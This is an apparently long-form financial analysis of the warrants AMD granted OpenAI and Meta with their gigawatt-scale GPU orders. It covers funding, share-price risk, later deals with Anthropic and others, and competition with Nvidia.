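OpenAI was losing money when it signed. It burned $2.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2025, according to The AI Report. *OpenAI takes its cut for expanding the AI boom*, a Reuters column published in The Daily Star, reported that OpenAI expected to burn more than $100 billion before becoming profitable in 2029. OpenAI's warrant expires in October 2030, so on that forecast it would be losing money for most of the time it has to earn AMD's shares.

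OpenAI could still pay for the first gigawatt without the warrants. Investors valued it at $500 billion, so it could have raised $10 billion to $17 billion by selling new shares worth 2% to 3.4% of that valuation. xpu.pub's *AMD Inks OpenAI Deal* (2025) predicted that OpenAI would sell equity. A data-center partner could also buy the chips and rent them to OpenAI, which would spread the cost over several years.

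The later gigawatts are harder to fund, partly because chips are only one of the costs of a data center. The Reuters column assumed a total cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, or $300 billion for AMD's six gigawatts and $800 billion for the 16 gigawatts in OpenAI's plans with AMD and Nvidia. xpu.pub estimated that OpenAI would have to spend more than $128 billion with AMD for the deal to raise AMD's earnings, and asked where OpenAI would find the money. The estimate assumes that the warrant shares are worth an average of $400 each, or $64 billion in total, and that AMD keeps half of its sales as gross profit.

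AMD's shares could fill part of this gap. If OpenAI sold its first 20 million shares for $9.1 billion, or $455 each, the proceeds would cover 54% of the next gigawatt of chips at a price of $16.7 billion, or 91% at $10 billion. At $200 a share, the sale would raise $4 billion, which would cover 24% or 40%. If the whole gigawatt, including everything besides the chips, costs $50 billion, $9.1 billion would cover 18% of it.

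The AI Report's claim that the shares pay for everything doesn't account for when OpenAI receives them. The last tranche vests only after OpenAI has bought all six gigawatts of chips, so it could help finance them only by repaying money OpenAI had borrowed to buy them. If that tranche has 40 million shares, then at $600 a share, $24 billion of the $96 billion would arrive after the purchases. The other 120 million shares would raise $72 billion only if OpenAI sold them all at $600, and they would raise less if it sold them earlier at lower prices to pay for chips.

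The accusation that the warrants finance the purchases is partly right for OpenAI. It could plausibly pay for a large part of the optional gigawatts with AMD shares, but not for the first gigawatt.

### Meta's ability to pay

Meta had spare cash in the year before it signed. *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of Meta's accounts, reports that the company spent $26.2 billion on share buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. A company that returns so much cash to its shareholders doesn't need a supplier's help to pay for chips. The analysis treats the AMD warrant as one of several ways AI suppliers lower the price without changing the invoice, which fits Meta at signing better than circular financing does.

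Meta's finances tightened during 2026. In the first nine months it spent $83.0 billion on capital projects and generated $96.9 billion of cash from its operations, which left $13.9 billion. It bought back no shares and took on $24.9 billion of new debt. Its forecast of $135 billion to $145 billion in capital spending for the full year implies $52 billion to $62 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operations generated cash at the same average rate as before, $32.3 billion a quarter, they would fall $20 billion to $30 billion short of covering that spending.

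The following year may be no easier, because Meta has $121.4 billion of non-cancelable commitments due in 2027, almost as much as the $129 billion its operations would generate in a year at the same pace. Some of those commitments may be operating costs already deducted from the cash-flow figure, so the pressure on Meta's cash is probably smaller than this comparison suggests.

On October 26, Meta began selling new shares to help pay for its AI spending. *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) described the plan to raise up to $95 billion as the largest equity raise in Meta's history. About $60 billion of it will be in new nonvoting shares, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026). The rest began as a $35 billion sale of common stock and convertible preferred stock (*Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion*,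 BNN Bloomberg, 2026), and Meta increased it to $37.5 billion.

The $37.5 billion is enough for 2.2 to 3.8 gigawatts of AMD's chips. Meta could probably have sold more, since Dina reports that investors asked for about five times the common stock on offer. Meta may not receive all the money at once, because it offered the common stock through forward sale agreements, under which a company usually gets the cash later, when it delivers the shares.

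The offering shows that Meta can no longer comfortably pay for its expansion with money from its own business. But Meta has high credit ratings (Aa3 and AA-) and investors were eager to fund it, so the offering isn't evidence that Meta needs AMD's shares. AMD planned to invest $1 billion in the offering on the same terms as other investors.

The warrant has become more useful to Meta, though. At the November price Scott used, the AMD shares it covers were worth $72.6 billion, about three-quarters of the $95 billion plan. If Meta earns them, it could sell them instead of some of its own shares. It would be misleading to call that the reason Meta can buy the chips, so the warrant still looks mainly like a price concession.

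### The replies to the accusation

#### AMD hands over no cash

Alta Densidad's *AMD ofrece acciones a OpenAI y Meta para asegurar las ventas* (2026) points out that AMD booked the third-quarter charge without announcing any transfer of that money to its customers. This is true, but AMD could get the same result with cash. Suppose it sold 20 million new shares for $9.1 billion and gave OpenAI a $9.1 billion rebate. AMD would have the same cash and the same number of shares outstanding as if it had given OpenAI the shares to sell.

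The Reuters column also calls the warrant "effectively a rebate", but one that doesn't hurt AMD's reported margin. The claim about margin is slightly overstated, because AMD has to deduct the shares' value at signing from its revenue. For 20 million of OpenAI's shares, that deduction is at most $3.3 billion, while an equivalent cash rebate would reduce revenue by $9.1 billion. AMD's reported sales would therefore be at least $5.8 billion higher with the warrant.

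#### The shares come after the purchases

A buyer must pay for the first gigawatt without using AMD's shares, and it can't take the shares and then refuse to order. The accusation that the warrants finance the purchases is therefore wrong about the binding commitments. It is harder to dismiss for the optional purchases, because shares earned from one gigawatt can help pay for the next.

#### Suppliers often finance their customers

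AMD's warrants are closer to a discount than to a loan, because OpenAI and Meta never have to return the shares. "Banker" is therefore the wrong word for AMD, since a bank expects repayment. Cape Fear Advisors argues that circular financing is ordinary, and that the simplest example is an unpaid invoice, because a supplier that lets a customer pay later is lending it money. The warrants differ from this example because the customer eventually pays the invoice.

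#### The buyers want the chips anyway

According to Colliander, Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research told Reuters that the incentives probably mattered for some of AMD's sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. His view answers the suspicion that nobody would want the chips without the shares, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI would pay for the chips.

The website ARPU suggests that AMD gave OpenAI the warrant in exchange for "strategic validation", because working with OpenAI forces AMD to improve its software quickly. On that view, AMD gets more than orders in return. The tax clauses are evidence against this, since AMD and both customers agreed not to treat the warrants as payment for services, but that tax treatment doesn't rule out a practical benefit.

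#### The stock market pays

AMD's market value had risen by about $78 billion by noon on the day of the OpenAI announcement, according to Levine (2025) in *OpenAI Is Good at Deals*. He imagined a negotiation in which AMD quotes that same $78 billion as the price of the six gigawatts of chips. If such a gain lasts, AMD's shareholders can give up tens of billions of dollars in shares and still gain overall. But the gain had shrunk to $63.4 billion by the end of that day, according to The AI Report, and OpenAI would have to wait more than a year for its first shares.

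### Borrowing against shares not yet earned

xpu.pub suggests that OpenAI could use the warrant as collateral for a loan. That would bring in cash before the shares arrive, and would undercut the reply that they come only after the purchases. The plan looks neat on paper: a bank lends OpenAI money for chips, buying the chips earns AMD's shares, and the shares repay the bank.

The collateral could become worthless just when a lender needs it. Suppose a bank lends OpenAI $4.5 billion, about half the value of 20 million AMD shares, toward the first gigawatt. If OpenAI runs out of money after buying 0.9 gigawatts, the tranche doesn't vest, and the bank is left with a claim on a struggling company. The bank would have the same problem if OpenAI got into difficulty while AMD's share price was below the threshold. The bank couldn't simply take over the warrant either, because that would normally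 require AMD's consent.

A bank that accepted these risks would be relying mainly on OpenAI's own credit, so the warrant would add little to what OpenAI could borrow. Shares make much better collateral once they are exercisable, but OpenAI could then sell them instead. Borrowing against the warrant is therefore most practical shortly before a tranche becomes exercisable, when it might bring the cash forward by a few months.

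The warrant may help OpenAI more when it sells equity, because its shareholders already bear the risk that it fails and can count the possible AMD shares in the company's value. Meta has little reason to try either method, since it can borrow on its own credit.

### What happens if AMD's shares fall

The net cost of AMD's chips is their price minus the value of the shares the buyer receives, so it rises for both buyers when AMD's share price falls. In the table below, the next gigawatt of chips costs $16.7 billion and earns the buyer 20 million shares, with a share-price threshold of $300. The net cost also depends on whether the price condition has already been met for good or AMD's share price must be above $300 when the buyer completes the purchase.

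| AMD's share price | Net cost if the price condition is already met | Net cost if the price must be above $300 |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| $453.46 | $7.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| $310 | $10.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| $290 | $10.9 billion | $16.7 billion |
| $150 | $13.7 billion | $16.7 billion |

Under the stricter rule, the net cost jumps by $6.2 billion when the share price falls from $310 to $290. The buyer might still earn the shares later if the price recovered before the warrant expired, so the real jump would be smaller. Under the looser rule there is no jump, and the peak above $600 that Insider Monkey reported in October 2026 may already have secured that protection for both buyers, though they would still lose value as the price fell. In this example, the drop from $600 to $453.46 raises the net cost by about 60%, even though AMD charges the same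 for the chips.

A slump in AI spending would probably lower AMD's share price, reduce demand for its chips and make it harder for OpenAI to raise money at the same time. The warrants would then give customers the least reason to place orders just when AMD most wanted them, and AMD would still have to pay suppliers for the components it had reserved. If AMD had offered an ordinary discount instead, it could increase the discount.

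AMD would have some protection, because it would issue fewer shares and both buyers would still have to take their first gigawatt. It could agree to lower the thresholds, but that alone wouldn't restore the incentive. At $150 a share, AMD would have to give a buyer about 60 million shares to match the $9.1 billion that 20 million were worth in November, which would triple the dilution.

OpenAI is more exposed than Meta to a slump in AMD's share price. If OpenAI planned to pay for its next gigawatt by selling AMD shares, a slump would take away some of the money as well as the incentive to buy, whereas Meta would mainly lose the incentive. Meta has $355.7 billion of leases that haven't started yet, for data centers, energy and related space, so it would still need chips to fill the buildings. But it has another $454.5 billion of commitments that it can't cancel, and AMD's optional gigawatts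 would be easier to cut than those.

Shares the buyers had already earned could worsen the fall in AMD's share price. If each had earned half of its warrant, together they would own almost 9% of AMD. A customer short of cash might sell its shares, pushing the price further below the next threshold.

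## Testing whether the warrant is AMD's standard offer

A standard offer is one that any large customer can expect to get. For its warrant to qualify, AMD would have to give it to several customers on similar terms, keep giving it after the first few deals, and win few large orders without it.

AMD's contracts with OpenAI and Meta are nearly identical, but that doesn't show that the warrant is standard. AMD might have offered warrants only to early customers, to win buyers for a new product, or only to customers placing very large orders. Either policy could have produced two similar contracts. What AMD offered later customers is better evidence. If they bought without warrants, that would suggest the warrant was a launch offer, though it might instead have been a reward for size if the first two customers also placed by far the largest orders.

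### AMD's large deals since October 2025

The last column of the table leaves out what customers pay for the chips themselves.

| Customer | Date | Volume | Equity | Direction of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 6, 2025 | Up to 6 gigawatts | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | At most $1.6 million from OpenAI to AMD |
| Meta | February 24, 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | At most $1.6 million from Meta to AMD |
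| Microsoft | July 20, 2026 | Helios racks | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic | July 22, 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | AMD to buy Anthropic shares | Up to $5 billion from AMD to Anthropic |
| Oracle | On AMD's August 2026 customer list | Helios racks | None reported | None reported |
| Cirrascale, HUMAIN, Tensorwave, Vultr | On AMD's August 2026 customer list | Helios racks | None reported | None reported |
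| Meta | October 27, 2026 | No new order | AMD to buy Meta shares | $1 billion from AMD to Meta |

The Microsoft entry comes from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026), and the August list comes from AMD's results for the June quarter.

None of the deals after February 2026 included a warrant, as far as AMD's announcements and accounts show. By December 5, 285 days had passed since AMD issued Meta's warrant, twice the time between OpenAI's warrant and Meta's.

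Equity is still part of AMD's deals with all three customers whose orders are measured in gigawatts, but since July AMD has been buying its customers' shares instead of giving them its own.

### The Anthropic deal

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and already used AMD's MI355X chips, agreed in July 2026 to install up to 2 gigawatts of the MI450 series in Helios racks, with AMD's Venice processors, networking and software. AMD announced that installation of the first gigawatt would begin in the first half of 2027, but did not promise to deliver all of it by then. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) describes the gigawatt as "due to arrive" in that half. This much faster schedule would require AMD to deliver 4,000 racks in six months, at the 250 kilowatts per rack assumed earlier.

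Unlike with OpenAI and Meta, AMD didn't mention a binding commitment to the first gigawatt, so the 2 gigawatts are a maximum and the minimum is unknown.

AMD announced no warrant for Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the chips, and AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AMD will also use Claude widely in its engineering and product teams, presumably as a paying customer, and the two companies will use Claude to speed up work on AMD's ROCm software.

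AMD won't necessarily invest the whole $5 billion. In its report for the June quarter, AMD disclosed that it had since made investment commitments of up to $5.0 billion, "subject to certain conditions", and expected to pay them through fiscal 2028. It didn't name the recipient, but the amount and date match the Anthropic deal. AMD hasn't published the conditions. If they are installation milestones and AMD pays equal amounts for each gigawatt, Anthropic would get $2.5 billion per gigawatt, or 15% to 25% of the price of the chips, using the earlier range of $10 billion to $16.7 billion per gigawatt.

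#### What the investment costs AMD

If AMD pays $5 billion for Anthropic shares worth $5 billion, it gives Anthropic no discount. If the shares are worth only $4 billion, the other $1 billion is in effect a discount of 3% to 5% on a two-gigawatt order. By comparison, Meta's warrant was worth an estimated 16% to 35% of its order at signing.

Anthropic would have done far better with a warrant like Meta's. OpenAI and Meta can each earn an average of 26.7 million AMD shares per gigawatt. At that rate, Anthropic would earn 53.3 million shares for 2 gigawatts, worth $10.5 billion at the price before the Meta announcement and $24.2 billion at the price on November 23. It would pay almost nothing for those shares, whereas it has to give up its own shares to get AMD's $5 billion.

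AMD's shareholders also avoid the dilution. Even if AMD raised the full $5 billion by selling new stock at $453.46 a share, it would issue only about 11 million shares, or 0.7% of the company.

Unlike the warrants, the investment uses cash. It equals 38% of the $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments that AMD had at the end of June. *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that AMD borrowed the $4.75 billion weeks after making the commitment to Anthropic. That is close to the size of the investment, but AMD also had $17.4 billion of other commitments due in the second half of the year, so the bonds weren't necessarily for Anthropic. They raised AMD's debt from $3.3 billion to about $8 billion, before any repayments.

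Unlike a warrant, the investment also exposes AMD's shareholders to a loss if Anthropic does badly, which could happen just when Anthropic stops ordering chips. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value after AMD had invested in full, AMD would lose $2.5 billion and might also lose the optional part of the order.

#### Why AMD may have offered different terms

Anthropic's maximum order is a third the size of Meta's, so AMD had less reason to make a large concession. But size can't explain the change in form, because AMD could have offered a third as many shares.

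AMD was also in a stronger position by July. OpenAI and Meta had already agreed to be early buyers of Helios, and Anthropic's installations would start months after theirs. But SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic had committed to buying billions of dollars' worth of chips from Google and Broadcom, and planned to use up to a gigawatt of Nvidia's. AMD therefore gave no shares to a customer that had other suppliers, though it did promise cash.

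Another possible reason is that moving a model to AMD's chips had become easier. According to 东方财富网's transcript, Su told analysts in November 2026 that one Anthropic engineer, using Claude, had got the company's latest model running on MI355X racks in a weekend. If warrants partly compensate customers for the work of switching software, AMD can offer less when that work takes days.

The accounting may also have helped. Unlike a warrant, an investment at a fair price doesn't reduce AMD's revenue, and it reduces AMD's profit only if it loses value.

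#### Backing Anthropic's data-center leases

AMD and Anthropic reportedly also discussed having AMD guarantee Anthropic's data-center leases, meaning AMD would pay the rent if Anthropic didn't. A landlord might then accept a tenant it would otherwise consider too risky, or charge it less. AMD didn't mention such a guarantee when it announced the deal.

As of June 27, 2026, AMD could have had to pay up to $4.1 billion under data-center lease guarantees. That was 25 days before it announced the Anthropic deal, and the guarantees could relate to any of its customers. After June 27, AMD also signed data-center leases of its own, with total payments of $9.5 billion over terms of up to 16 years. These leases start in 2027 and 2028, when Anthropic will be installing its racks. AMD might plan to let Anthropic use the buildings, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that, and AMD might equally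 need them for its own work or for another customer.

A guarantee is much cheaper than a warrant if the tenant stays solvent. If AMD had a 10% chance of having to pay the full $4.1 billion, the guarantee's expected cost would be $410 million. But several tenants could fail in the same slump, which would also hurt AMD's sales.

### AMD's purchase of Meta shares

AMD announced its $1 billion investment in Meta's share offering on October 27, 2026, in a release about its partnership with Meta. Dina notes that Nvidia had pledged $3 billion to the same fundraising.

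The purchase doesn't appear to change the February deal. A week later, International Business Times still reported the original terms for Meta's warrant. AMD also agreed to invest on the same terms as other investors, so it isn't paying Meta a premium that would amount to a further discount on chips.

The amount is small for both companies. It would buy Meta 6% to 10% of a gigawatt of AMD's chips and equals 1.4% of the $72.6 billion that the shares under Meta's warrant were worth on November 23. Meta had far more demand for its stock than it needed, so it didn't depend on AMD's money.

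The investment is therefore better evidence of a close relationship than of a new way to win orders. Meta had placed its order eight months earlier, and AMD reported no increase in the order. In the statement Lilly quotes, Su emphasized years of technical collaboration with Meta on processors, GPUs and software.

### Buyers with no reported equity

Microsoft and Oracle are a useful test, because both are important enough to have asked for a warrant. Neither appears to have received one, since AMD's report for the June quarter describes only OpenAI's and Meta's warrants. The report also discloses large commitments AMD made after the quarter ended, so it would probably have mentioned a large warrant granted to Microsoft in July.

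The third-quarter charge also suggests that the warrant isn't AMD's standard offer. Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle had Helios racks running by early November, so a similar warrant for any of them should have started to affect AMD's accounts, but International Business Times links the charge only to OpenAI and Meta.

A small warrant is harder to rule out. US companies must promptly report private issues of equity of at least 1% of their shares, which for AMD is about 16.3 million shares. A warrant just below that threshold would still cover stock worth $7.4 billion at the November 23 price. AMD should list smaller issues in its quarterly reports, but they would attract much less attention.

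Sales to cloud companies also don't prove that AMD can win the largest orders without giving away shares. AMD didn't give order sizes in its August list, and the list would include even a company that has installed only a few racks to see whether its own customers want them.

Some of these orders may depend on OpenAI's warrant, because racks that Microsoft or Oracle bought to rent to OpenAI could count toward the warrant's milestones. In that case, the warrant would have helped AMD get the order even though the cloud company received no equity.

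AMD can also support a cloud company in other ways. At the end of June, it had commitments to rent computing capacity from cloud providers over several years. AMD expects to use that capacity itself or assign it to others. If a provider buys AMD's chips knowing that AMD will rent some of them back, it takes less risk on the purchase, even without a warrant.

On this evidence, the warrant isn't AMD's standard offer. AMD gave warrants on similar terms to OpenAI and Meta, but apparently to nobody after February 2026, and Anthropic agreed to a gigawatt-scale deal without one. The warrant could still be AMD's offer for orders of about 6 gigawatts, since AMD has announced no other order that large. Another order that size would help settle this. If AMD won it without a warrant, the first two warrants would look like a launch offer.

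### What Su and Hu have said

Comments by AMD's chief executive and its finance chief, Jean Hu, in November 2026 give little guidance about further warrants. Existing warrants were a major topic on the analyst call, according to 东方财富网. In the remarks on revaluations and dilution that Colliander reports, Hu discusses the shares AMD has already promised to OpenAI and Meta, and neither commits AMD to another warrant nor rules one out.

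AMD's managers said that customers wanted more chips than AMD could supply, and that shortages of wafers, memory and packaging limited its growth. Su also raised her forecast for 2027 because customers had expanded their plans and AMD had secured more components. A company in that position gains little by paying for extra orders, because filling them may leave fewer chips for other buyers.

That could change with AMD's next generation of chips. Su said AMD was working closely with several leading AI labs to prepare the MI500 series for multi-gigawatt installations the labs are planning. Those orders could be as large as OpenAI's and Meta's, so they would be a better test of whether the warrant is standard than another sale of a few hundred racks.

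### Cerebras and Marvell

Other suppliers have given large customers the right to buy their shares. Colliander reports that Cerebras, an American AI chip maker, gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment. He also reports that Marvell, which designs networking and custom chips for data centers, gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares. He sees these deals as part of a growing trend in which chip and cloud companies use equity to secure long-term purchases from a few AI customers.

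The Cerebras deal seems similar in purpose to AMD's, since OpenAI received equity in a supplier and promised to spend heavily. OpenAI's $20 billion commitment to Cerebras is larger than its binding commitment to AMD, estimated at $10 billion to $17 billion. The commitment alone doesn't show which supplier gave the larger discount, because that also depends on how many Cerebras shares OpenAI can earn, what it pays for them and what they are worth.

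Marvell's deal may be much less generous than AMD's, depending on what the $12.2 billion measures. If it is the total price Google must pay for the shares, and Marvell set that price at the market level, Google gains only if Marvell's shares rise. After a 20% rise, Google would make $2.4 billion, whereas a one-cent warrant for the same shares would give it stock worth $14.6 billion. If the $12.2 billion is instead the value of the shares, and Google pays almost nothing for them, Marvell gave away stock worth about 39% of what Meta could earn from AMD, with AMD's shares valued at their price before the Meta announcement.

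The practice therefore isn't unique to AMD, and seems to depend on how badly a supplier needs a particular customer. AMD, Cerebras and Marvell all sell far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and OpenAI, Meta and Google can each provide years of sales. The customers' bargaining skill may matter too, since OpenAI obtained equity from two of the three suppliers.

Nvidia has taken equity in its customers rather than giving them its own. AMD's deal with Anthropic looks more like Nvidia's approach than like AMD's deals with OpenAI and Meta. This fits the idea that a challenger gives away shares while it is weak and stops when demand for its products grows. The Meta deal fits less well, because AMD gave Meta as many shares as it gave OpenAI, even though AMD's position had improved by then.

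### Why a third 10% warrant would be harder to grant

A third warrant for 160 million shares would bring the total to 480 million. AMD has 1,640 million shares today. The table shows how much of the company its other shareholders would own if customers acquired every share covered by the warrants.

| Warrants exercised in full | New shares | Other shareholders own |
|---|---|---|
| One | 160 million | 91.1% |
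| Two | 320 million | 83.7% |
| Three | 480 million | 77.4% |
| Four | 640 million | 71.9% |

The third warrant would reduce their ownership by 6.3 percentage points, slightly less than the 7.4 points for the second. Each warrant adds to the total dilution, but these percentages alone don't make the third worse than the second.

The main obstacle to making the warrant a standard offer is AMD's share price. At $453.46, 160 million shares are worth $72.6 billion, compared with $31.5 billion before the Meta announcement. A $100 billion order would bring AMD about $54 billion in gross profit at its June-quarter margin. Even if the conditions halved the warrant's value, it would equal two-thirds of that profit, and it would exceed the entire gross profit on a $60 billion order.

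AMD could avoid this problem with a smaller warrant. At the November price, 69 million shares, or about 4% of the company, would match the $31.5 billion. But the next customer might compare its offer with Meta's by number of shares rather than dollar value, as Meta seems to have done with OpenAI's.

AMD would also need new share-price targets. The final threshold of $600 was about three times the share price before the Meta announcement. Applying the same multiple to $453.46 gives a target of nearly $1,400, which would value AMD's existing shares at about $2.3 trillion. A customer might doubt it would earn its last tranche and ask for easier terms. But lower targets would give AMD's other shareholders less in return for the dilution.

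A third warrant of the same size might also require a shareholder vote. Nasdaq, where AMD's stock trades, generally requires one before a company privately issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing shares at below the market price. OpenAI's and Meta's warrants together cover about 19.6%, and the third would bring the total to about 29%. Separate deals don't automatically count as one for this purpose, so the rule might not apply, but AMD's lawyers would have to consider it.

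OpenAI and Meta would also have reasons to dislike a third warrant. If they had earned all their shares, the new warrant would cut each company's stake from 8.2% to 7.5%. Unless the order that came with it made AMD more valuable, each would lose up to $5.5 billion on its shares at the November price. Both could also ask for new shares with their next orders.

Anthropic accepted an investment from AMD, and Microsoft and Oracle apparently accepted no equity at all, but they would have less reason to accept those terms again if AMD gave another customer a tenth of the company. If AMD had to offer 26.7 million shares with every gigawatt, the roughly 3 gigawatts that its customers plan to install in 2027 would earn them 80 million shares, or almost 5% of AMD in one year. At $453.46 each, those shares would be worth $36 billion, while the chips would bring in $30 billion to $50 billion of revenue.

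AMD might still make an exception for a customer that would open a new part of the market. Google and Amazon are the obvious candidates, since AMD didn't name either among its Helios customers in August. AMD would have more reason to make an exception if a slump left it with unsold chips and lowered its share price, because the shares it gave away would then be worth less.

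## Testing whether the orders were won from Nvidia

A customer can order AMD's chips without buying fewer from Nvidia. Suppose a buyer plans to buy 5 gigawatts of chips from Nvidia and then orders 1 gigawatt from AMD. That order could affect Nvidia in three ways.

| Effect | In the example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The buyer cuts its Nvidia order to 4 gigawatts | Canceled or smaller Nvidia orders, unsold Nvidia chips, AMD's sales growing faster than Nvidia's |
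| Overflow | The buyer wanted 6 gigawatts and Nvidia could deliver only 5 | Nvidia selling all it can make while the buyer takes chips from both |
| Leverage | The buyer uses the AMD order to get 5% off its 5 gigawatts from Nvidia | Lower prices or better terms from Nvidia, and a buyer that stops after its minimum AMD order |

At $20 billion a gigawatt, the 5% discount would save the buyer $5 billion. One order can have more than one of these effects, and outsiders don't know what OpenAI or Meta would have bought without AMD's shares. Only replacement takes a sale from Nvidia, though leverage can reduce Nvidia's profit.

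### Meta's orders from both companies

Days before the AMD deal, Meta announced a long-term partnership to use millions of Nvidia chips and other equipment (Chapman, 2026, *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*).

Meta's AMD order is measured in gigawatts and its Nvidia order in chips, so comparing them requires a rough conversion. At the 250 kilowatts per rack assumed earlier, a gigawatt of AMD equipment contains 288,000 GPUs, and 6 gigawatts contain about 1.7 million. "Millions" of Nvidia chips means at least 2 million. If most of those are GPUs, the Nvidia order is about seven times Meta's binding 1-gigawatt commitment to AMD, and larger than the deal's 6-gigawatt maximum.

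The announcements came only days apart, so Meta probably negotiated both orders at the same time and knew roughly how much it would buy from each supplier. Meta clearly didn't drop Nvidia for AMD, though it might have ordered even more from Nvidia if AMD hadn't been available.

Meta also uses the two companies' chips for partly different work. Its Muse models and AI agents run on Nvidia infrastructure, according to KSL's *Nvidia, Meta deepen AI ties with $3 billion investment deal*. Dina reports that Meta uses AMD's GPUs for training and for ranking and recommending content, while AMD's server processors support the Muse agent. Zuckerberg called AMD "a key partner in building out the compute that's running our frontier models", which could refer to the processors, the GPUs or both. If Meta moved much of Muse from Nvidia's chips to its custom AMD GPU, that would be good evidence that AMD's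 chips were replacing Nvidia's.

In October 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $3 billion in Meta's share offering, three times as much as AMD did. Nvidia and Meta also agreed to work on making Muse faster and cheaper to run. TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia* (2026) mentions reports that Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for large customers, was also interested in the offering.

Nvidia's $3 billion investment wasn't much of a favor to Meta, because investors wanted far more of Meta's stock than was on offer. The investment is therefore weak evidence that Meta won a concession by having AMD as an alternative. The engineering help might be worth more to Meta, since a small saving on every use of Muse adds up across its billions of users. But Nvidia has its own reasons to help a large customer's models run well on its chips, and might have done so without any pressure from AMD.

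### OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia

OpenAI planned in September 2025 to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, compared with up to 6 gigawatts from AMD. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as its systems went into service, but the two companies had signed only a letter of intent, which is less firm than a purchase contract. When OpenAI announced the AMD deal two weeks later, Altman called it "incremental" to OpenAI's work with Nvidia and said OpenAI planned to buy more from Nvidia over time. He had good reason to reassure his main supplier, but his statement also fits his complaint earlier that year that OpenAI had run out of GPUs.

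The Nvidia plan changed in February 2026, when OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion, less than a third of the original maximum. OpenAI also said it would use 5 gigawatts of capacity on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of systems, with 3 gigawatts for running models and 2 for training them.

OpenAI's 5 gigawatts from Nvidia are five times its binding commitment to AMD, but slightly less than the 6 gigawatts it could buy from AMD in total. If OpenAI eventually took all 6 and used no more than 5 from Nvidia, it would be reasonable to argue that AMD had replaced some of Nvidia's sales. But because AMD's first gigawatt is still far from complete, the cost of building data centers better explains a smaller Nvidia plan than competition from AMD does.

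OpenAI also rents much of its computing capacity, so Nvidia records some of the chips OpenAI uses as sales to cloud companies. Nvidia is shipping Vera Rubin racks to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Microsoft and Oracle are also installing AMD's Helios racks, so they too are adding a supplier without dropping Nvidia.

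#### Why Nvidia can pay in cash

Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and Meta total $33 billion, about half of its $65.3 billion profit in its latest quarter. With $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments, AMD couldn't have matched Nvidia's offer to OpenAI, which helps to explain why AMD used shares.

Nvidia gives a customer cash in return for the customer's shares, while AMD issues its own shares to the customer for one cent each. A customer that wants cash before it buys chips may prefer Nvidia's method, but one that can pay for the chips itself should prefer AMD's, because it gives up none of its own equity. Colliander reports that Nvidia is also looking for new ways to finance its customers' chip purchases, so AMD can't count on keeping any advantage it gets from better terms.

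### AMD's sales compared with Nvidia's

If AMD were replacing Nvidia on a large scale, AMD's data-center sales should be growing faster than Nvidia's. In the year to the latest quarter, they grew slightly more slowly. The table uses figures from NVIDIA, secwatch.observer and AMD's November results. Nvidia's revenue for the year-earlier quarter is calculated from its growth rate.

| | AMD | Nvidia |
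|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | September 26, 2026 | October 25, 2026 |
| Total revenue | $13.4 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data-center revenue | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Data-center revenue a year earlier | $4.3 billion | $51.2 billion |
| Data-center growth over the year | 97% | 110% |
| Forecast total revenue, next quarter | About $17 billion | About $130 billion |

Over the year, Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue grew by $56.4 billion and AMD's by $4.2 billion. AMD's share of the two companies' combined data-center revenue fell from 7.7% to 7.4%.

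The comparison isn't exact, because Nvidia's quarter ended a month later and its total includes a large networking business. More importantly, AMD's total includes its EPYC server processors, most of which compete with Intel's processors rather than Nvidia's GPUs.

#### AMD's AI chips on their own

AMD didn't publish separate revenue figures for its AI chips and server processors. But according to 东方财富网, it expects AI revenue to overtake server-processor revenue in the fourth quarter, so AI chips must have brought in less than half of third-quarter data-center revenue, or under $4.3 billion. Nvidia's data-center revenue was at least 25 times that. In 2024, it was about 20 times AMD's Instinct revenue, based on Nvidia's pace of sales that year.

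AMD's AI revenue also appears to have grown more slowly than Nvidia's. Kovar reports that AMD's server-processor sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled over the year. AMD's whole data-center division grew 97%, so the rest of it, mostly AI chips, must have grown by less than that. Nvidia's data-center business grew 110%, which suggests that AMD lost ground in AI chips during the first year after its OpenAI deal.

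That year is too early for a full test of the warrants, because AMD shipped few of the chips they cover. AMD reported that its data-center revenue rose from $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The warrants did not affect its accounts in the first half of 2026, so none of that growth appears to have come from sales that earned AMD shares for OpenAI or Meta.

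Qualifying sales were probably modest even in the third quarter, when AMD's charge corresponded to roughly 2.6 million to 3.4 million shares. If each buyer earns shares at an even rate of 26.7 million per gigawatt, that equals about 0.1 gigawatt of chips, worth $1 billion to $2 billion. The true figure could be quite different because the vesting schedule is unpublished.

#### The first signs of a narrower gap

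AMD's forecast for the fourth quarter is more favorable. If its PC, gaming and embedded businesses again bring in $4.8 billion, total revenue of $17 billion would leave about $12.2 billion for the data-center division, 43% more than in the third quarter. At least half of that, or about $6.1 billion, would come from AI chips.

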